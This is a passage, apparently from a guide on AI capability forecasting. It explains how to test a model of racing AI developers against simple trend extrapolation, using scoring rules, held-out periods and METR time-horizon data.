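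A race model adds inputs that are even harder to measure than the speed of doublings, so forecasters should test it with extreme values before trusting the results. With one developer, the model should reproduce the single-actor forecast. With enmity at zero, no developer should give up safety to win. If the nearest rival is 20 years behind, moving it to 21 should change nothing. These checks won't prove that the model is right, but each takes a few minutes and can expose an error that thousands of random draws would miss.

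### Tests against a plain trend

The most convincing test is to predict a developer's response before a rival's launch. Suppose a race model gives a 70 percent chance that the developer will release a new model within a month of the launch, while its usual release schedule implies 40 percent. After ten launches, the forecaster can compare the two forecasts by their average squared error, where lower is better. If the developer released within a month seven times, the race model scores 0.21 and the schedule 0.30. If it did so four times, the race model scores 0.33 and the schedule 0.24.

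With only ten launches, a forecast that had exactly the right probability would still score worse than the other about one time in six. The forecaster should also write down any release dates the developer has already announced. Otherwise a launch like o3-mini's, which kept to its earlier schedule, will count in the race model's favour.

Held-out periods provide more data. The forecaster fits the model to events up to the end of 2025, freezes it and forecasts 2026. The held-out period should include a change in the competition, such as a new developer or a much smaller lead, because otherwise the race model and the trend will predict nearly the same outcomes. But unlike someone making predictions in advance, anyone building a model in December 2026 already knows that OpenAI paused training in August and may have chosen response rules that happen to fit.

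Simple trend extrapolation can be hard to improve on. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* compared four AI models, from o3 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with METR's original trend, in which time horizons double every seven months. All four were only one to three months ahead of the trend, so their time horizons were 10 to 35 percent longer than predicted. A more complicated forecasting model has to be more accurate than that to justify the extra work.

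It helps to add complexity in stages. METR's *Notes* include a February 2026 version of the AI Futures Model that has only eight parameters and predicts almost complete automation of AI research in about 2032. A forecaster could compare a straight line, this small model, the full model, and the full model with responses to rivals. If the full model forecasts no better than the small one, it makes more sense to add the responses to rivals to the small one, where their effect is easier to see.

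The forecaster should choose the measure and the form of the trend before looking at the results. Epoch AI tested whether four measures of capability accelerated around the time reasoning models arrived. On one, WeirdML V2, a single straight line fitted best, perhaps because models get only five attempts at each task and no outside tools.

Judgements of AI 2027 also depend heavily on the measure. A self-assessment found that the scenario ran only moderately too fast in 2025. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the scenario with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google, and found that its forecast task lengths at 80 percent reliability were more than 100 times too long. Part of that gap reflects a difference in tasks rather than forecasting error, because the work inside those companies is messier than the tasks in METR's tests.

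It is safer to test a forecast of how fast time horizons grow than a forecast of their level. ErnestScribbler calculated that a systematic error in estimates of how long the tasks take people could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At a doubling time of 131 days, that would shift the date of a milestone by about five months. If a race model predicted the date three months more accurately than the trend did, the improvement might therefore be due only to measurement error.

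### When to leave the game out

A forecaster should include the race model in the headline number only if it has predicted developers' responses better than a simple trend and adding it would change a decision that depends on the forecast.

In the example with four draws, suppose a government would act if the average risk were above 50 percent. The forecast is 33 percent with responses off and 37.5 percent with them on, so the government does nothing either way and the forecaster can use the simpler version. If the government would instead act on a one-in-five chance that the risk is 70 percent or more, the forecaster needs the version with responses, because one of its four draws has a risk of 75 percent.

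The race model can't be tested fairly against the past when the question is about an event that has never happened, such as the theft of a leading developer's model or a legal limit on research. In that case, the forecaster can run the race model as a separate scenario, state that its response rules are untested, and leave the headline number unchanged.
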